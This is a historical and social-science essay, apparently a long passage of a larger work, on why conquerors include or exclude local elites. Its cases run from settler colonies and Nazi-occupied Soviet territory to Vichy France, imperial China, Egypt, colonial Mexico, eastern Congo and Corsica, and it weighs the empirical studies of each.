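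The terms worsened when France left that rivalry by giving up Canada in 1763. The British commander in North America, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back the gifts that native allies expected, and several nations captured British forts that year in what became known as Pontiac's War. The British went back to giving gifts and banned settlement west of the Appalachian Mountains because they were too weak in the interior to do much else. After American independence, some nations found an ally in Britain, but it stopped backing them after its war with the United States ended in 1815. Congress passed the removal law fifteen years later.

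A variation on the earlier example, again with made-up numbers, shows how demand for land and the balance of power interact. Suppose a region brings a colony 10 a year through trade with its native people, but would bring 100 as settler farmland. Taking the land would cost 10 a year in troops and officials, and would risk a war costing 200.

- If the yearly chance of war is 50%, taking the land yields 100 − 10 − 100 = −10, so the colony is better off trading.
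- If the chance falls to 10%, taking the land yields 100 − 10 − 20 = 70, and the native leaders can't offer enough trade to match it.

The settlers want the same thing in both cases, and only the difficulty of taking it has changed. Wolfe is therefore probably right about the motive, but native military strength and outside allies do more to explain the timing.

Another objection is that settlers sometimes did want native labour. Cattle stations in northern Australia relied on Aboriginal stockmen, often for little or no pay, well into the twentieth century. In Queensland, the Native Police, a force of Aboriginal troopers led by white officers, killed many Aboriginal people on the frontier. In 1815 Governor Macquarie of New South Wales gave a man named Bungaree a brass plate declaring him chief of the Broken Bay tribe. These arrangements show that settlers could use native people as workers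 and intermediaries without giving them a secure share in anything.

Critics also complain that Wolfe's concept is too broad. If massacre, deportation and citizenship can all count as elimination, it is hard to think of a policy that would disprove the theory. The argument is more useful as a claim about when native leaders lose their bargaining power. Disease complicates even this version, because epidemics killed huge numbers of native people and greatly weakened the survivors, so some of the collapse would have happened whatever the settlers wanted.

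### German rule in the occupied Soviet territories

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and soon controlled the Baltic states, Belorussia, Ukraine and much of western Russia. Its leaders wanted the land for German settlers and the grain for Germany, and expected millions of people to starve as a result. Their forces murdered the Jewish population and shot Communist officials. Most of the local people who offered to help the Germans came from outside the Communist elite, and many were nationalists or people the Soviet government had persecuted.

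Germany had many possible collaborators. Historians have long known that many people in Ukraine and the Baltic states hated Soviet rule. In the University of Oslo's *Many Russians hoped that Hitler would free them*, the historian Johannes Due Enstad disputes the common view that ethnic Russians were loyal to Stalin's regime when the Germans arrived. He studied north-west Russia, a region at the heart of the old Russian state.

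German leaders turned down many of these offers because they regarded Slavs as racially inferior and did not want to share the country with them. When followers of the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera declared a pro-German state in Lviv, the Germans arrested its leaders and later held Bandera in a concentration camp. Andrei Vlasov, a captured Soviet general, offered in 1942 to help raise a Russian army against Stalin. Hitler let propagandists use Vlasov's name but did not allow him a real army until late 1944, when Germany was close to defeat.

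At lower levels, the Germans needed local help. They appointed local mayors and village elders, and local police helped them murder Jews. They also kept most of the Soviet collective farms, which made it easier to seize the harvest. Like William, they excluded people at the top while relying on existing institutions below. The limited role that the occupiers were prepared to give local collaborators is one of the central questions in *Collaboration in Belorussia during the Second World War* (Rein, 2005).

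One exception was a Russian movement led by Bronislav Kaminsky, which ran its own administration and fought the partisans in an area under German military rule between Orel and Kursk. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* notes that most people know the movement only for its part in the sack of Warsaw in 1944. Kaminsky's men were useful to the German army, which suggests that Germany could have recruited more Russians on similar terms. But his men also terrorised civilians, so more collaboration would not necessarily have meant better treatment for the population.

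### Did exclusion cost Germany the war?

Alexander Dallin studied popular attitudes to the German occupation in an interim report for the US Air Force, *Reactions to the German Occupation of Soviet Russia* (1952). His book *German Rule in Russia* (1957) argued that the Germans squandered an opportunity to win people over. On this view, they drove potential allies to the partisans, who attacked railways and tied down troops behind the front.

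German brutality surely helped the partisans, but most of it fell on ordinary people, through starvation, forced labour and the burning of villages. Someone whose village the Germans had burned had reason to join the resistance whether or not they cared about Bandera's arrest. The occupation is therefore good evidence that terror creates enemies, but much weaker evidence about the effect of excluding elites.

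Terrain and Soviet support also mattered. German rule in Ukraine was extremely harsh, but Soviet partisans struggled more in its open steppe than in the forests and marshes of Belorussia. The forests around Bryansk hid Red Army units that the German advance had cut off, and large partisan forces later made their headquarters there. Moscow sent the partisans commanders and weapons, and many more people joined once Germany seemed likely to lose.

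The Red Army decided the outcome. It stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941, when the partisan movement was still small, and destroyed a German army at Stalingrad by early 1943. In June 1944 partisans helped by damaging the railways in Belorussia shortly before a Soviet offensive shattered the German forces there, but that offensive involved well over a million Soviet soldiers.

Better treatment of collaborators might have brought Germany more soldiers and more grain, but hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens already served in or alongside its forces, and it still lost. The Nazi leadership was also unlikely to make them a generous offer, because it had gone to war to take their land.

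### When exclusion paid

Norman England and the settler colonies had some advantages that the German occupation lacked. Here "paid" means only that the conqueror gained.

| Case | Replacement elite | What the conqueror wanted | Outside ally of the excluded | Result for the conqueror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England after 1071 | William's followers | Land and the peasants on it | None after the Danes left | Lasting control |
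| United States after 1815 | A fast-growing settler population | Mostly land | None | Lasting control |
| Australia | Settlers and officials | Mostly land | None | Lasting control |
| German-occupied East | Too few Germans | Land, grain and labour | The Soviet state | Expulsion within about three years |

Conquerors can replace a local elite only if they have enough people to govern the territory, and it helps if those people are willing to stay. William's followers were willing to stay in England because their new estates were there. The Mongols destroyed Khwarazm's ruling dynasty but still employed Persians, because they had too few administrators of their own to replace the existing ones.

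Excluding local elites is more attractive to conquerors who want land more than people, but England shows that conquerors may do it even when they want the people too. A conqueror who needs the people to keep working can remove their lords and leave the villages alone. Germany starved and killed the population from which it was trying to extract grain and labour, which made both harder to get.

The lack of an outside ally may be the most important condition. William came closest to losing the north when the Danes arrived, and native nations in North America lost much of their leverage when the French and then the British stopped competing for their help. The Soviet partisans had the support of the Red Army, one of the largest armies in history.

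Four cases chosen with their outcomes already known can't prove that these conditions are sufficient. Kazan also fits them imperfectly, because Moscow had its own officials and soldiers to install there but still faced decades of revolts.

### Which empires and elites we remember

The best-documented cases also tend to be those in which the conqueror included local elites. Empires that last for centuries produce more documents, buildings and historians than those that collapse quickly. Elites that join the conqueror leave inscriptions and family papers, while those he destroys may be known only from his account. Caesar, who executed the council of the Veneti, is the main source for what happened to them. Domesday Book is a rare exception. It records the names of the previous owners because William's officials needed them to settle who now had a right to the land.

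Cases where exclusion succeeded can also be missing from the record of empires. The United States and Australia now appear on most lists as countries rather than empires. If we count the princes of British India as evidence about empires but leave out the Cherokee, we will overestimate how often exclusion failed.

An empire's long survival may also lead it to include local elites. Caracalla's grant of citizenship came more than two centuries after Augustus became emperor, by which time many local families had long experience of Roman law and government. An empire that collapses after three years has no time to reach that stage. Rulers also sometimes offer inclusion when they are desperate, which can create the opposite bias by making inclusion look like a cause of collapse. Hitler, for example, gave Vlasov his army too late for it to matter, but recruiting Russians did not cause Germany's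 defeat.

Published data on the lifespans of empires cannot settle the question. Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. The lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means an old empire was no more likely to end in the next year than a new one. His estimate implies that an empire had about a 37% chance of ending in any given century (1 − e^−0.46).

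If this is right, some empires will last a long time by luck. Even if all 41 had been equally fragile, we would expect about four of them to survive for more than 500 years. Rome's long life alone is therefore not evidence that it had a better policy.

Other studies disagree about the pattern. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) also finds an exponential distribution, with a typical scale of 300 years, but argues that long-lived empires behave differently from short-lived ones. An article on the website Resilience reports a larger study in which the risk of a state ending rose for two centuries and then levelled off. Rising risk would be evidence against the idea that states become steadily safer as they absorb local elites, though absorption could still help states that are becoming fragile for other reasons.

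These studies measure how long states lasted, not how they treated the people they conquered. Arbesman's empires are hard to sort into inclusive and exclusive ones because most used both policies, as Rome did with the Veneti and the Aedui. Even a perfect sorting would leave about 20 empires in each group, and lifespans vary so much that the difference between the two groups' averages would have a margin of error of roughly 140 years in either direction. If inclusion added fifty years to the life of a typical empire, the effect would probably not be detectable in these data.

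## Does including elites reduce resistance? The measured evidence

The earlier example assumed that keeping a local elite cut the yearly chance of revolt from 8% to 2%. Those numbers were made up, and the lifespans of whole empires vary too much to estimate real ones from. Researchers have therefore compared towns, districts or ethnic groups whose elites a ruler treated differently. Iyer did this for India, but measured schools and roads rather than loyalty.

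### Two zones in occupied France

After Germany defeated France in June 1940, the armistice split the country along a *demarcation line*. The German army occupied the north and the Atlantic coast. A French government based in Vichy and led by Marshal Philippe Pétain ran most of the south, which had no German garrisons at first.

Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, used the line as a natural experiment. They compared communes, the smallest French municipalities, on either side of it in the departments of Charente, Cher, Saône-et-Loire and Vienne. If the line's exact route was arbitrary, villages a few kilometres apart on opposite sides should have been similar except for who governed them, so a sudden jump in resistance at the line would be an effect of the type of rule. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity design*.

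"Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule" compares the number of acts of sabotage and armed attacks on either side of the line between German-occupied and Vichy France. It repeats the comparison for bands of between 10 and 25 kilometres around the line. Resistance was significantly lower on the Vichy side.

Ferwerda and Miller attribute this to co-optation. Vichy gave power to the French right and persecuted the Communists. In their account, groups with a share in government were less likely to resist, and violence was worse in regions dominated by groups the regime had shut out.

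The conqueror, the war and the countryside were the same on both sides of the line, so this would be excellent evidence that including elites reduces resistance, but only if the line was arbitrary.

### The railways along the line

Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, argue that the Germans drew the line to keep important railways on their own side. Three days before the armistice talks, Hitler discussed terms with his generals, and Alfred Jodl sketched the line on a map, taking care to keep two routes in the German zone. One ran across central France from Belfort, near the German frontier, to Nantes in the west, and the other south from Tours through Bordeaux to Spain.

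Those railways were also the Resistance's main target. At least 66% of the sabotage in the four departments was directed at railways, and 78% of all the sabotage took place in the 17% of communes that had a double-track line, which usually meant a main line.

Kocher and Monteiro therefore compared communes with double-track lines only with each other, and likewise for communes without them. The table shows the results for communes within 20 kilometres of the demarcation line, using Ferwerda and Miller's own sabotage counts. The numbers of communes and the overall averages are calculated from the published figures.

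| | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| Communes with a double-track line | 106 | 33 |
| Acts of sabotage in each, on average | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Communes without one | 266 | 305 |
| Acts of sabotage in each, on average | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average for all communes | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The average commune in the German zone had about twice as much sabotage as one in the Vichy zone. But sabotage was slightly lower in the German zone both among communes with main lines and among those without. Its average was higher only because it had three times as many communes with main lines.

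The results are less clear within 5 kilometres of the demarcation line. Sabotage there was higher on the German side, with 3.4 acts against 2.3 in communes with a main railway line and 0.24 against 0.03 in those without one. The comparison covers only 103 communes, so these gaps could easily be due to chance, but they don't rule out some effect of Vichy rule.

The timing of the attacks is another problem, because Germany occupied the Vichy zone too in November 1942 and stopped using the demarcation line as a barrier early the next year. Of the 686 acts of sabotage with complete dates, only 32 happened before then. More than half of the recorded attacks came after the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, when the Resistance was trying to stop German troops from reaching the front. A group from the former Vichy zone could walk a few kilometres and blow up a main line on the other side, and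 the attack would count as resistance to direct German rule.

### Ferwerda and Miller's reply

Ferwerda and Miller responded in 2015 with a paper called *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*. By Kocher and Monteiro's account, they made four main points:

- German commanders and later negotiators changed the route locally for all sorts of reasons, so railways weren't the only thing that determined it.
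- The main line to Bordeaux was about 20 kilometres from the demarcation line in two of the departments, too far away to affect the narrower comparisons.
- Railway sabotage was still higher in the German zone after they adjusted for the total length of track, counting double track twice.
- Resistance groups were local, and a list of Allied railway targets included few places in the four departments.

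Kocher and Monteiro accept that other considerations shifted the line in places, but point out that the comparison fails even if the line ended up beside the railways by accident. They also object to counting double track as only twice as important as single track, because a main line from Germany to the Atlantic mattered far more to the German army than a branch line between two small towns. Ferwerda and Miller found no statistically significant difference between the zones in sabotage per kilometre of multiple-track railway. The Allied target list came from a narrower plan to wreck hoists and turntables in railway depots.

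Adjusting for track length can't fix the comparison, because places along main lines also differ in other ways. Main lines connect large towns and follow major roads, and people build factories near them. Le Creusot, which had France's most important munitions works, was near the east–west line, and Hitler wanted to keep it.

Kocher and Monteiro's objection undermines the natural experiment, so the French data don't show whether leaving government to Vichy reduced resistance.

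Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, argue that political competition within France helped prevent nationalism from turning into wholesale resistance. A conqueror might therefore gain by favouring one side, though this argument doesn't show how much Germany gained.

*Lines of Demarcation* (2016) also argues more generally that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the historical research behind it. Before accepting that a mapmaker's error divided two villages in Orissa, we would need archival evidence of the error.

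### Buying out strongmen in early medieval China

The Northern Wei dynasty (386–534) came from the steppe and conquered northern China. Chinese aristocrats held much of the countryside. Their families had built fortified strongholds during the wars of the fourth century. Peasants fled to these strongholds for safety and became the lords' dependants, which kept them off the state's tax and army rolls.

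In 485–486 the dynasty began appointing its own agents in the villages to register the population, and started redistributing land. Both measures threatened the aristocrats' hold over their dependants. In *Leviathan's Offer*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2021) asked whether the dynasty compensated the aristocrats. They collected the careers and family backgrounds of 2,590 elite members from official histories and tomb inscriptions, and mapped the strongholds.

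The study used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much two groups change. Suppose districts with strongholds supplied two officials before the reform and six afterwards, while other districts went from three to four. The stronghold districts gained four and the others gained one, so the estimated effect of the reform would be three officials. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

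Chen and colleagues found a large and lasting rise in the number of aristocrats from stronghold districts who received government posts. These men became more likely to hold senior office in the central government, but not at the regional level. They also became more likely to serve as governors, usually away from home. Roman emperors rarely posted a senator to his native province, for similar reasons.

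The aristocrats also received more of the posts that controlled appointments and promotions. Chen and colleagues think this eased the commitment problem, because aristocrats who chose officials could fill the government with people who owed them their careers, making it harder for the ruler to go back on the bargain. They found no increase in purges of these aristocrats after the reform, and the aristocrats were more likely to be promoted.

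Rebellions didn't become more common in the stronghold districts after the reform. This is consistent with successful co-optation and contrasts with reforms in Mexico under the Bourbon kings and in tsarist Russia, which set off widespread unrest. But there is no way to compare strongmen who were compensated for the reform with strongmen who weren't, so the evidence that the dynasty gave them offices is much stronger than the evidence that the offices kept them quiet. They might have stayed quiet because they feared the army.

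The dynasty later alienated one elite while including another. The soldiers in its northern frontier garrisons, many of them descendants of the original conquerors, lost status after the court moved south in the 490s. They revolted in the 520s, and the dynasty split in two about ten years later.

In Chen and colleagues' model of the bargain, a ruler who is too weak can't get the aristocrat to accept any offer, because the aristocrat would rather rely on his own defences. A ruler who is strong enough may prefer force, since he can take over the district without conceding anything. Compensation is most attractive to rulers of intermediate strength.

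### Closing the route to office in 1905

The Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century and ruled it as the Qing dynasty, kept its civil service examination, the main way for Chinese families to enter the governing elite. The government limited how many candidates from each place could pass at the entry level. In September 1905 it abruptly abolished the examination system and, according to China Data Lab's *Did the End of China's Examination System Spur Its Revolution?*, replaced it with a less transparent way of recruiting officials. The dynasty fell after the revolution of 1911.

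*Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2016) tested whether abolishing China's civil service examination in 1905 contributed to the 1911 revolution. Every prefecture lost the examination at the same time, but those with larger quotas relative to their population lost more opportunities. If disappointed candidates turned against the dynasty, revolutionary activity should have grown most in those prefectures. Across 262 prefectures, Bai and Jia found that where quotas per person were higher, people were more likely to join the revolution after the abolition, and there were more uprisings in 1911.

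Places with large quotas could have differed in other ways, such as being richer or having more schools. Bai and Jia therefore also looked for causes of high quotas that should have had no other connection with revolution. One was the number of small rivers in a prefecture. Rivers helped determine how many counties it contained, and counties had their own quotas. The result held up, although rivers may also have affected politics in other ways, for example through trade.

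Students who went to Japan also contributed to the revolution. Sun Yat-sen and other exiles founded the Revolutionary Alliance in Tokyo in August 1905, a month before the exams were abolished, so any comparison of the years before and after will pick up both events. The pattern across prefectures is harder to explain by the Alliance alone, unless it recruited more successfully in high-quota places for some unrelated reason.

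The abolition may also have led to unrest by changing how people who still had power behaved. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (2022) examines local elites who collected surtaxes to pay for public works. Under the old system, a man caught in corruption could lose his chance of higher status. Once the abolition removed that chance, he had less reason to avoid corruption. Protests against elites rose more in prefectures where prospects of promotion had been better.

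This is close to Myerson's idea that the hope of a later reward keeps an official honest. It also complicates Bai and Jia's explanation, because some of the unrest of these years may have come from ordinary people angry with the gentry rather than from gentry angry with the dynasty.

Bai and Jia measured the effect of taking away an opportunity that families had planned around for generations. A conqueror who never offered it might face less anger. Their result, even if correct, is therefore a better argument against withdrawing inclusion than for granting it.

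### Ethnic groups and civil war since 1945

Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min studied a much broader sample in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010). They used the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which covers more than 700 politically relevant ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2005. Country experts judged how much access each group's leaders had to central power in each year. A group might dominate the government, be a junior partner in it, have only regional autonomy, or face active discrimination.

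Cederman, Wimmer and Min found that people claiming to represent a group were more likely to start an armed conflict with the government if the group was more excluded from power, especially if it had recently lost power. Conflict was also more likely if the group could mobilise more people or had fought the government before. The effect of recent loss fits both the Chinese examination and the Albanian nobles who fought under Skanderbeg after the Ottomans reduced their position.

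The wide coverage makes it unlikely that one unusual country explains the result. But these governments chose whom to exclude. A president may keep a group's leaders out of his cabinet because he expects the group to rebel, and the later rebellion then looks like a result of exclusion. Cederman, Wimmer and Min adjusted for earlier conflict, which only partly solves this problem because a president may know about threats that have not yet led to fighting.

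The comparison could instead understate the benefit of including groups, because a president may give posts to the leaders he fears most. The included groups would then have been more dangerous to begin with.

### The danger from rivals inside the government

*The Enemy Within* (2011), the political scientist Philip Roessler's study of coups and rebellions in sub-Saharan Africa, offers an explanation for why so many rulers exclude rivals even if doing so makes civil war more likely. A minister or general can seize power much more quickly than a rebel in a distant province, because he already has access to the capital and its troops. Rulers who push rivals out of government reduce the risk of a coup but increase the risk of civil war.

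Suppose, hypothetically, that an excluded rival has a 10% chance of starting a rebellion each year, and that one rebellion in ten overthrows the ruler. The ruler then has a 1% chance of losing power each year. If he brings the rival into government, the yearly chance of a coup attempt is 4%, but half of all attempts succeed, so he has a 2% chance of losing power. He is safer excluding the rival, even though exclusion makes violence more than twice as likely and the population would suffer far more in a civil war than in most coups.

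A commitment problem makes this worse. The ruler and his rival might both prefer to share power, but neither can be sure that the other won't strike first. A ruler who quietly moves loyal troops into the capital to protect himself gives his rival a reason to act before it's too late.

Roessler's later book, *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* (2016), examines Darfur in western Sudan. In 1991 the government quickly defeated a small rebel force that had entered Darfur, with the help of allies there who knew the area. At the end of the decade President Omar al-Bashir broke with Hassan al-Turabi, the leader of the Islamist movement that had brought him to power. Many Darfuri Islamists had sided with Turabi, and the government no longer trusted them. When another rebellion began in 2003, some of its leaders came from this group, and the government had lost many of the people who could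 have told it what was happening. It turned to militias that attacked civilians on a huge scale.

The two Darfur rebellions also differed in size, support and other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the purge. But Bashir did avoid being overthrown by his former allies, and faced a terrible war instead.

A conqueror is in less danger of a coup if he leaves local rulers at home than if he brings them to court or puts them in command of his troops. The Nizam of Hyderabad could have joined a rebellion against the British, but he could not have taken over the government in London. Posting strongmen to the capital, as the Northern Wei did, separates them from their followers but gives them a chance to build support within the government. A ruler would therefore need to know more than Cederman, Wimmer and Min's result, which leaves out what included elites might do to him.

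### Choosing which elite to include in Egypt

A conqueror can also reduce both risks by including only people whose interests already match his own. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 after defeating a nationalist movement led by the army officer Ahmad Urabi. Egypt kept its ruling dynasty and some form of parliament, so the occupation superficially appears to have left local institutions alone.

In *Precolonial Elites and Colonial Redistribution of Political Power*, Hartnett and Saleh assembled data on that parliament's members and used a difference-in-differences comparison. After 1882 the British shifted seats from the rural middle class, which had tended to oppose them, to large landowners. The shift was greater in cotton-growing provinces, where Britain had more at stake economically.

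Counting the institutions that survived conquest would miss this change. It would also be hard to tell whether seats in parliament made the landowners loyal, because the British chose people who already shared their aims.

Hartnett and Saleh measured parliamentary seats, not resistance, and the parliament had little power over the British. Choosing friendly elites didn't keep Egypt quiet indefinitely. In 1919 the British set off a national uprising by deporting Saad Zaghloul, who was demanding independence. He came from a family of village headmen, the class that had lost seats, but he had also served as minister of education and of justice under the occupation.

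### How close these cases come to overwhelming force

These studies have measured different things under rulers of very different strength:

| Study | Whose share in power changed | What the researchers counted | The ruler's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferwerda and Miller | The French right under Vichy | Sabotage and armed attacks | A strong army fighting other great powers |
| Chen and colleagues | Aristocrats with strongholds | Government posts, with rebellions as a check | Able to reform, but wary of the aristocrats |
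| Bai and Jia | Examination candidates | Revolutionaries and uprisings | Weak, and recently defeated in foreign wars |
| Cederman, Wimmer and Min | Leaders of ethnic groups | Outbreaks of armed conflict | Varied, but often weak |
| Roessler | Rivals in African governments | Coups and rebellions | Often unsure of its own army |
| Hartnett and Saleh | Landowners and the rural middle class | Seats in parliament | Much stronger than any local opponent |

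The evidence that losing a share in power leads to resistance is fairly good, though it comes mostly from governments that people had a realistic chance of defeating. The study of Britain in Egypt is closest to the case of an empire with overwhelming force, but it doesn't measure resistance. None of the studies provides a number that could replace the 8% and 2% in the worked example.

Even a reliable estimate of how much elites help prevent revolts would matter less to a stronger conqueror. In the example, where a revolt cost 200, the elite's help in preventing revolt was worth 12 a year. If the conqueror could put down a revolt at a cost of 10, the same help would be worth only 0.6 a year and would hardly affect his decision.

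Military superiority doesn't necessarily make revolts easy to suppress. The United States defeated Iraq's army in about three weeks in 2003, then dissolved it and barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from public jobs. Many of those who lost their positions were Sunni Arabs, and an insurgency that drew heavily on Sunni areas lasted for years. American troops could win almost any open battle, but they often couldn't tell who was planting the bombs.

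In 2006 the Americans in Iraq began working with Sunni tribal leaders, and they later paid tens of thousands of local fighters, many of them former insurgents, to work with them. Violence fell sharply in 2007 and 2008. Scholars still disagree about how much of the fall was due to these new allies, because the United States had also sent about 30,000 more troops and militias had already driven many people out of mixed neighbourhoods in Baghdad.

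## Why rulers later replaced the elites they had relied on

The Sunni fighters the Americans hired in Iraq did not keep their positions for long. The Iraqi government began to take over paying them in October 2008. It promised a fifth of them jobs in the security forces and the rest civilian work, but many got neither. The Shia parties that led the government distrusted the fighters and needed them less now that violence had fallen.

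Other rulers have dropped their local partners in the same way. The Ottomans, in the second of Inalcik's two stages of conquest, and the British, under the doctrine of lapse, both removed dynasties they had once found useful. If this is the usual pattern, rulers include local elites only until they can manage without them.

### Mexico after the epidemics

When the Spanish and their indigenous allies captured the Aztec capital in 1521, the Crown had almost no officials in Mexico. It relied on *encomenderos*, men with the right to collect tribute and labour from particular indigenous communities. In return, they defended the area and were supposed to convert its people to Christianity.

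Most encomenderos were Spanish conquistadors, who collected tribute through native lords. The Mexican case is therefore good evidence about how rulers replace intermediaries, but less direct evidence about how they treat conquered elites.

The Crown began restricting the encomenderos' rights in 1523. When it tried to restrict them much further in 1542, encomenderos in Peru overthrew the colonial government and killed the viceroy, so the king backed down. Yet by 1600 salaried royal officials had taken over from encomenderos in much of central Mexico.

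Garfias and Sellars (2017), in *From Conquest to Centralization*, argue that epidemics made it possible for the Spanish Crown to replace the encomenderos with its own officials. The indigenous population of central Mexico fell by about 90% in a century, mostly because of disease. In their model, the Crown can collect more revenue by ruling directly, but it has to pay for new officials and risks revolt. The encomenderos may fight to keep their income, and ordinary people may rebel while nobody is keeping order.

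The epidemics reduced both risks. They broke up the communities that might have organised a revolt and left the survivors with more land. Tribute was a tax on households, so the encomenderos' income fell too. Suppose an encomendero collects 40 a year and would have to spend 15 of it to hold off the Crown. Resistance is worthwhile at first, but not after an epidemic cuts his income to 4. He has even less reason to fight if he can make money from a mine or a farm.

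To test this, Garfias and Sellars used the historian Peter Gerhard's guides to colonial Mexico. For up to 158 districts, they recorded the population and the share of encomiendas (the encomenderos' grants) that the Crown had taken over by 1550, 1570, 1600 and 1645. Using difference-in-differences, they found that the Crown's share rose faster where the population fell more. A population loss of about 60% raised the Crown's share by roughly 8 percentage points.

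This comparison could mislead, because encomenderos who overworked people may themselves have caused deaths. Garfias and Sellars therefore also used weather to predict population losses. Outbreaks of a disease called *cocoliztli*, which rodents probably spread, tended to follow a severe drought that ended in heavy rain, and tree rings show where this happened. When Garfias and Sellars used only the losses that this weather predicted, the same 60% loss raised the Crown's share by 29 percentage points.

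The margins of error run from about 0 to 17 points for the first estimate and from about 7 to 53 for the second, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The second estimate leaves out Yucatán, which has no usable tree-ring records. The population there stayed relatively dense, and encomenderos survived well into the eighteenth century.

The evidence that fear of revolt explains the pattern is weaker. The effect seemed larger where people spoke fewer languages and so could organise more easily, but this could be due to chance. However, the Crown moved faster in less populated districts, whereas if it had cared only about revenue, it should have started with the richest and most populous ones.

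Replacing intermediaries could backfire. Garfias and Sellars argue in *When State Building Backfires* (2018) that later efforts to centralise taxes in Mexico divided local elites from national ones. The local elites then did less to keep the peace, which made it easier for peasant revolts to start and spread.

### Armed groups and village chiefs in eastern Congo

Some armed groups in eastern Congo took over from local chiefs within a few years. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a 2024 working paper by Soeren Henn and colleagues, covers 106 villages in North Kivu province. In 2015, the researchers asked residents who had governed their village since 1990. They identified 249 episodes in which one of 41 armed groups, including government forces, controlled a village for at least a month, and collected information on 306 chiefs.

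The study measured a chief's power by combining answers to more than twenty questions, including whether he took office according to custom, how well he managed people, and whether villagers believed he could control the rain or protect them from thieves. Armed groups delegated more to powerful chiefs, especially in running the village and settling disputes. They delegated less to chiefs from their own ethnic group, possibly because these chiefs had no more authority with the villagers than the group did.

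Henn and colleagues then followed how each group ruled the same village from year to year. At first, chiefs often held meetings to persuade villagers to accept the group. Over time these meetings became rarer, and the group took over administering justice. It also introduced its own tolls, market taxes and forced loans. They therefore call ruling through existing authorities a "temporary solution".

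The findings on justice support this conclusion better than those on taxation. Chiefs kept collecting taxes for the armed groups, even slightly more often, so villagers ended up paying both. The results for later years also come only from groups that held a village for that long. Although the timing suggests that the chiefs' meetings helped villagers accept the groups, villagers may just have got used to the groups.

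The government's own forces are an awkward exception:

| | All armed groups | Government forces |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in control of a village | 4.2 years | 7.0 years |
| Chief organised the head tax | 68% | 19% |
| Chief administered justice | 23% | 45% |
| Chief administered the village | 26% | 77% |
| Chief held political power | 20% | 69% |

Government forces stayed longest but left the most tasks to chiefs, except in taxation. This suggests that experience alone is not enough to produce direct rule. Soldiers may have had little reason to take over these tasks because chiefs already had an official place in the Congolese state.

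President Mobutu had tried to end that arrangement in the late 1960s and early 1970s by issuing decrees that abolished the chiefs' customary authority, but resistance was so widespread that he gave up. He had an army and a national administration, so his failure suggests that chiefs can be too hard to remove even for a ruler who wants direct rule and has the officials for it.

To replace intermediaries, a ruler also needs to know what people can pay. According to *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* (Garfias and Sellars 2021), a ruler who can't observe the local economy may do best to give tax collectors wide discretion, because they will then work harder. As he learns more, he can identify and punish underperforming collectors, so he keeps more of the revenue and governs more directly. In the earlier example, the largest share the conqueror would concede fell from 62% to 10% for similar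 reasons.

### War and direct rule in Europe

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that direct rule arose in Europe mainly because of war. In his account, rulers of large European states governed mostly through landlords, clergy and town oligarchs until a few centuries ago, though these elites kept much of the revenue and could refuse to cooperate. As armies became larger and more expensive, rulers needed more taxes and recruits than these intermediaries would provide, so they built administrations that reached ordinary households.

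France was Tilly's most dramatic example. The revolutionaries of 1789 abolished the old provinces and the powers of the lords, and Napoleon later appointed a prefect to run each department. The change was violent, and in 1793 an attempt to conscript soldiers helped set off a huge revolt in the Vendée, in western France.

Tilly also emphasised that rulers had to bargain for what they took. People who paid taxes and served in the army demanded something in return, such as representation or legal protection. A ruler who stopped depending on a few lords could therefore come to depend on a much larger number of taxpayers.

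But war doesn't always favour direct rule. Fear of invasion, for example, made the Ottoman sultans slower to annex their vassals. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that competition between states matters only once their capacity to interact is high. Its two main cases are the Oyo Empire in West Africa, where this capacity was low, and Mysore in southern India, where it was high. Mysore's rulers removed many local chieftains and collected more revenue themselves to pay for their wars, but the British still defeated them.

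Replacing elites also makes sense only if a ruler expects to stay in power long enough to benefit from a new administration. Garfias, in *Elite Competition and State Capacity Development*, uses post-revolutionary Mexico to argue that rulers invest in the state when their rivals are temporarily weak. The Crown's takeover after the epidemics also fits this argument. A war may give a ruler a reason to replace his intermediaries but may also be the worst time to do it.

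### When people no longer need the intermediary

Indirect rule can also break down even when the ruler still wants it. Siroky and Mueller, in *The Limits of Indirect Rule*, argue that it works only while the ruler monopolizes revenue. Their example is Corsica, which France conquered in 1769. For generations, local notables handed out public jobs and subsidies from Paris in return for votes. Many held office in Paris as well as on the island, and they had good reason to discourage Corsican nationalism.

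For *Containing Nationalism* (2021), a later study, Siroky, Mueller and colleagues asked 264 local experts about 105 communes. They counted a commune as indirectly ruled if the same group had dominated it for thirty years. People wanted more autonomy where more of them spoke Corsican, but only in communes that were not indirectly ruled.

In the 2015 regional election, the predicted nationalist vote was also higher in communes with more demand for autonomy. Where the same group had stayed in power, it rose from 18% in communes with the least demand to 35% in those with the most. Elsewhere it rose from 10% to more than 50%.

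Demand for autonomy was also higher in communes that depended more on tourism. People who earn a living from tourists don't need a notable to find them a job. One municipal employee told the researchers about pretending to support the boss's son in an election because a contract was up for renewal.

The notables lost control because residents and political rivals had found other income, not because the notables had gained money of their own. When France gave the notables more freedom over spending after 1982, their grip on many communes tightened.

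An intermediary who gains his own revenue poses a different danger, because he can turn against the ruler. The princes of Moscow used the tribute they kept to become stronger than the Golden Horde. Muhammad Ali, the Ottoman governor of Egypt from 1805, built an army with the profits of state monopolies and nearly overthrew the sultan in the 1830s.

The Corsican results are suggestive but not conclusive. For 65 of the communes, the researchers had only one expert's opinion. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because when nationalists win a commune they end the old group's domination, and the commune then counts as one without indirect rule.

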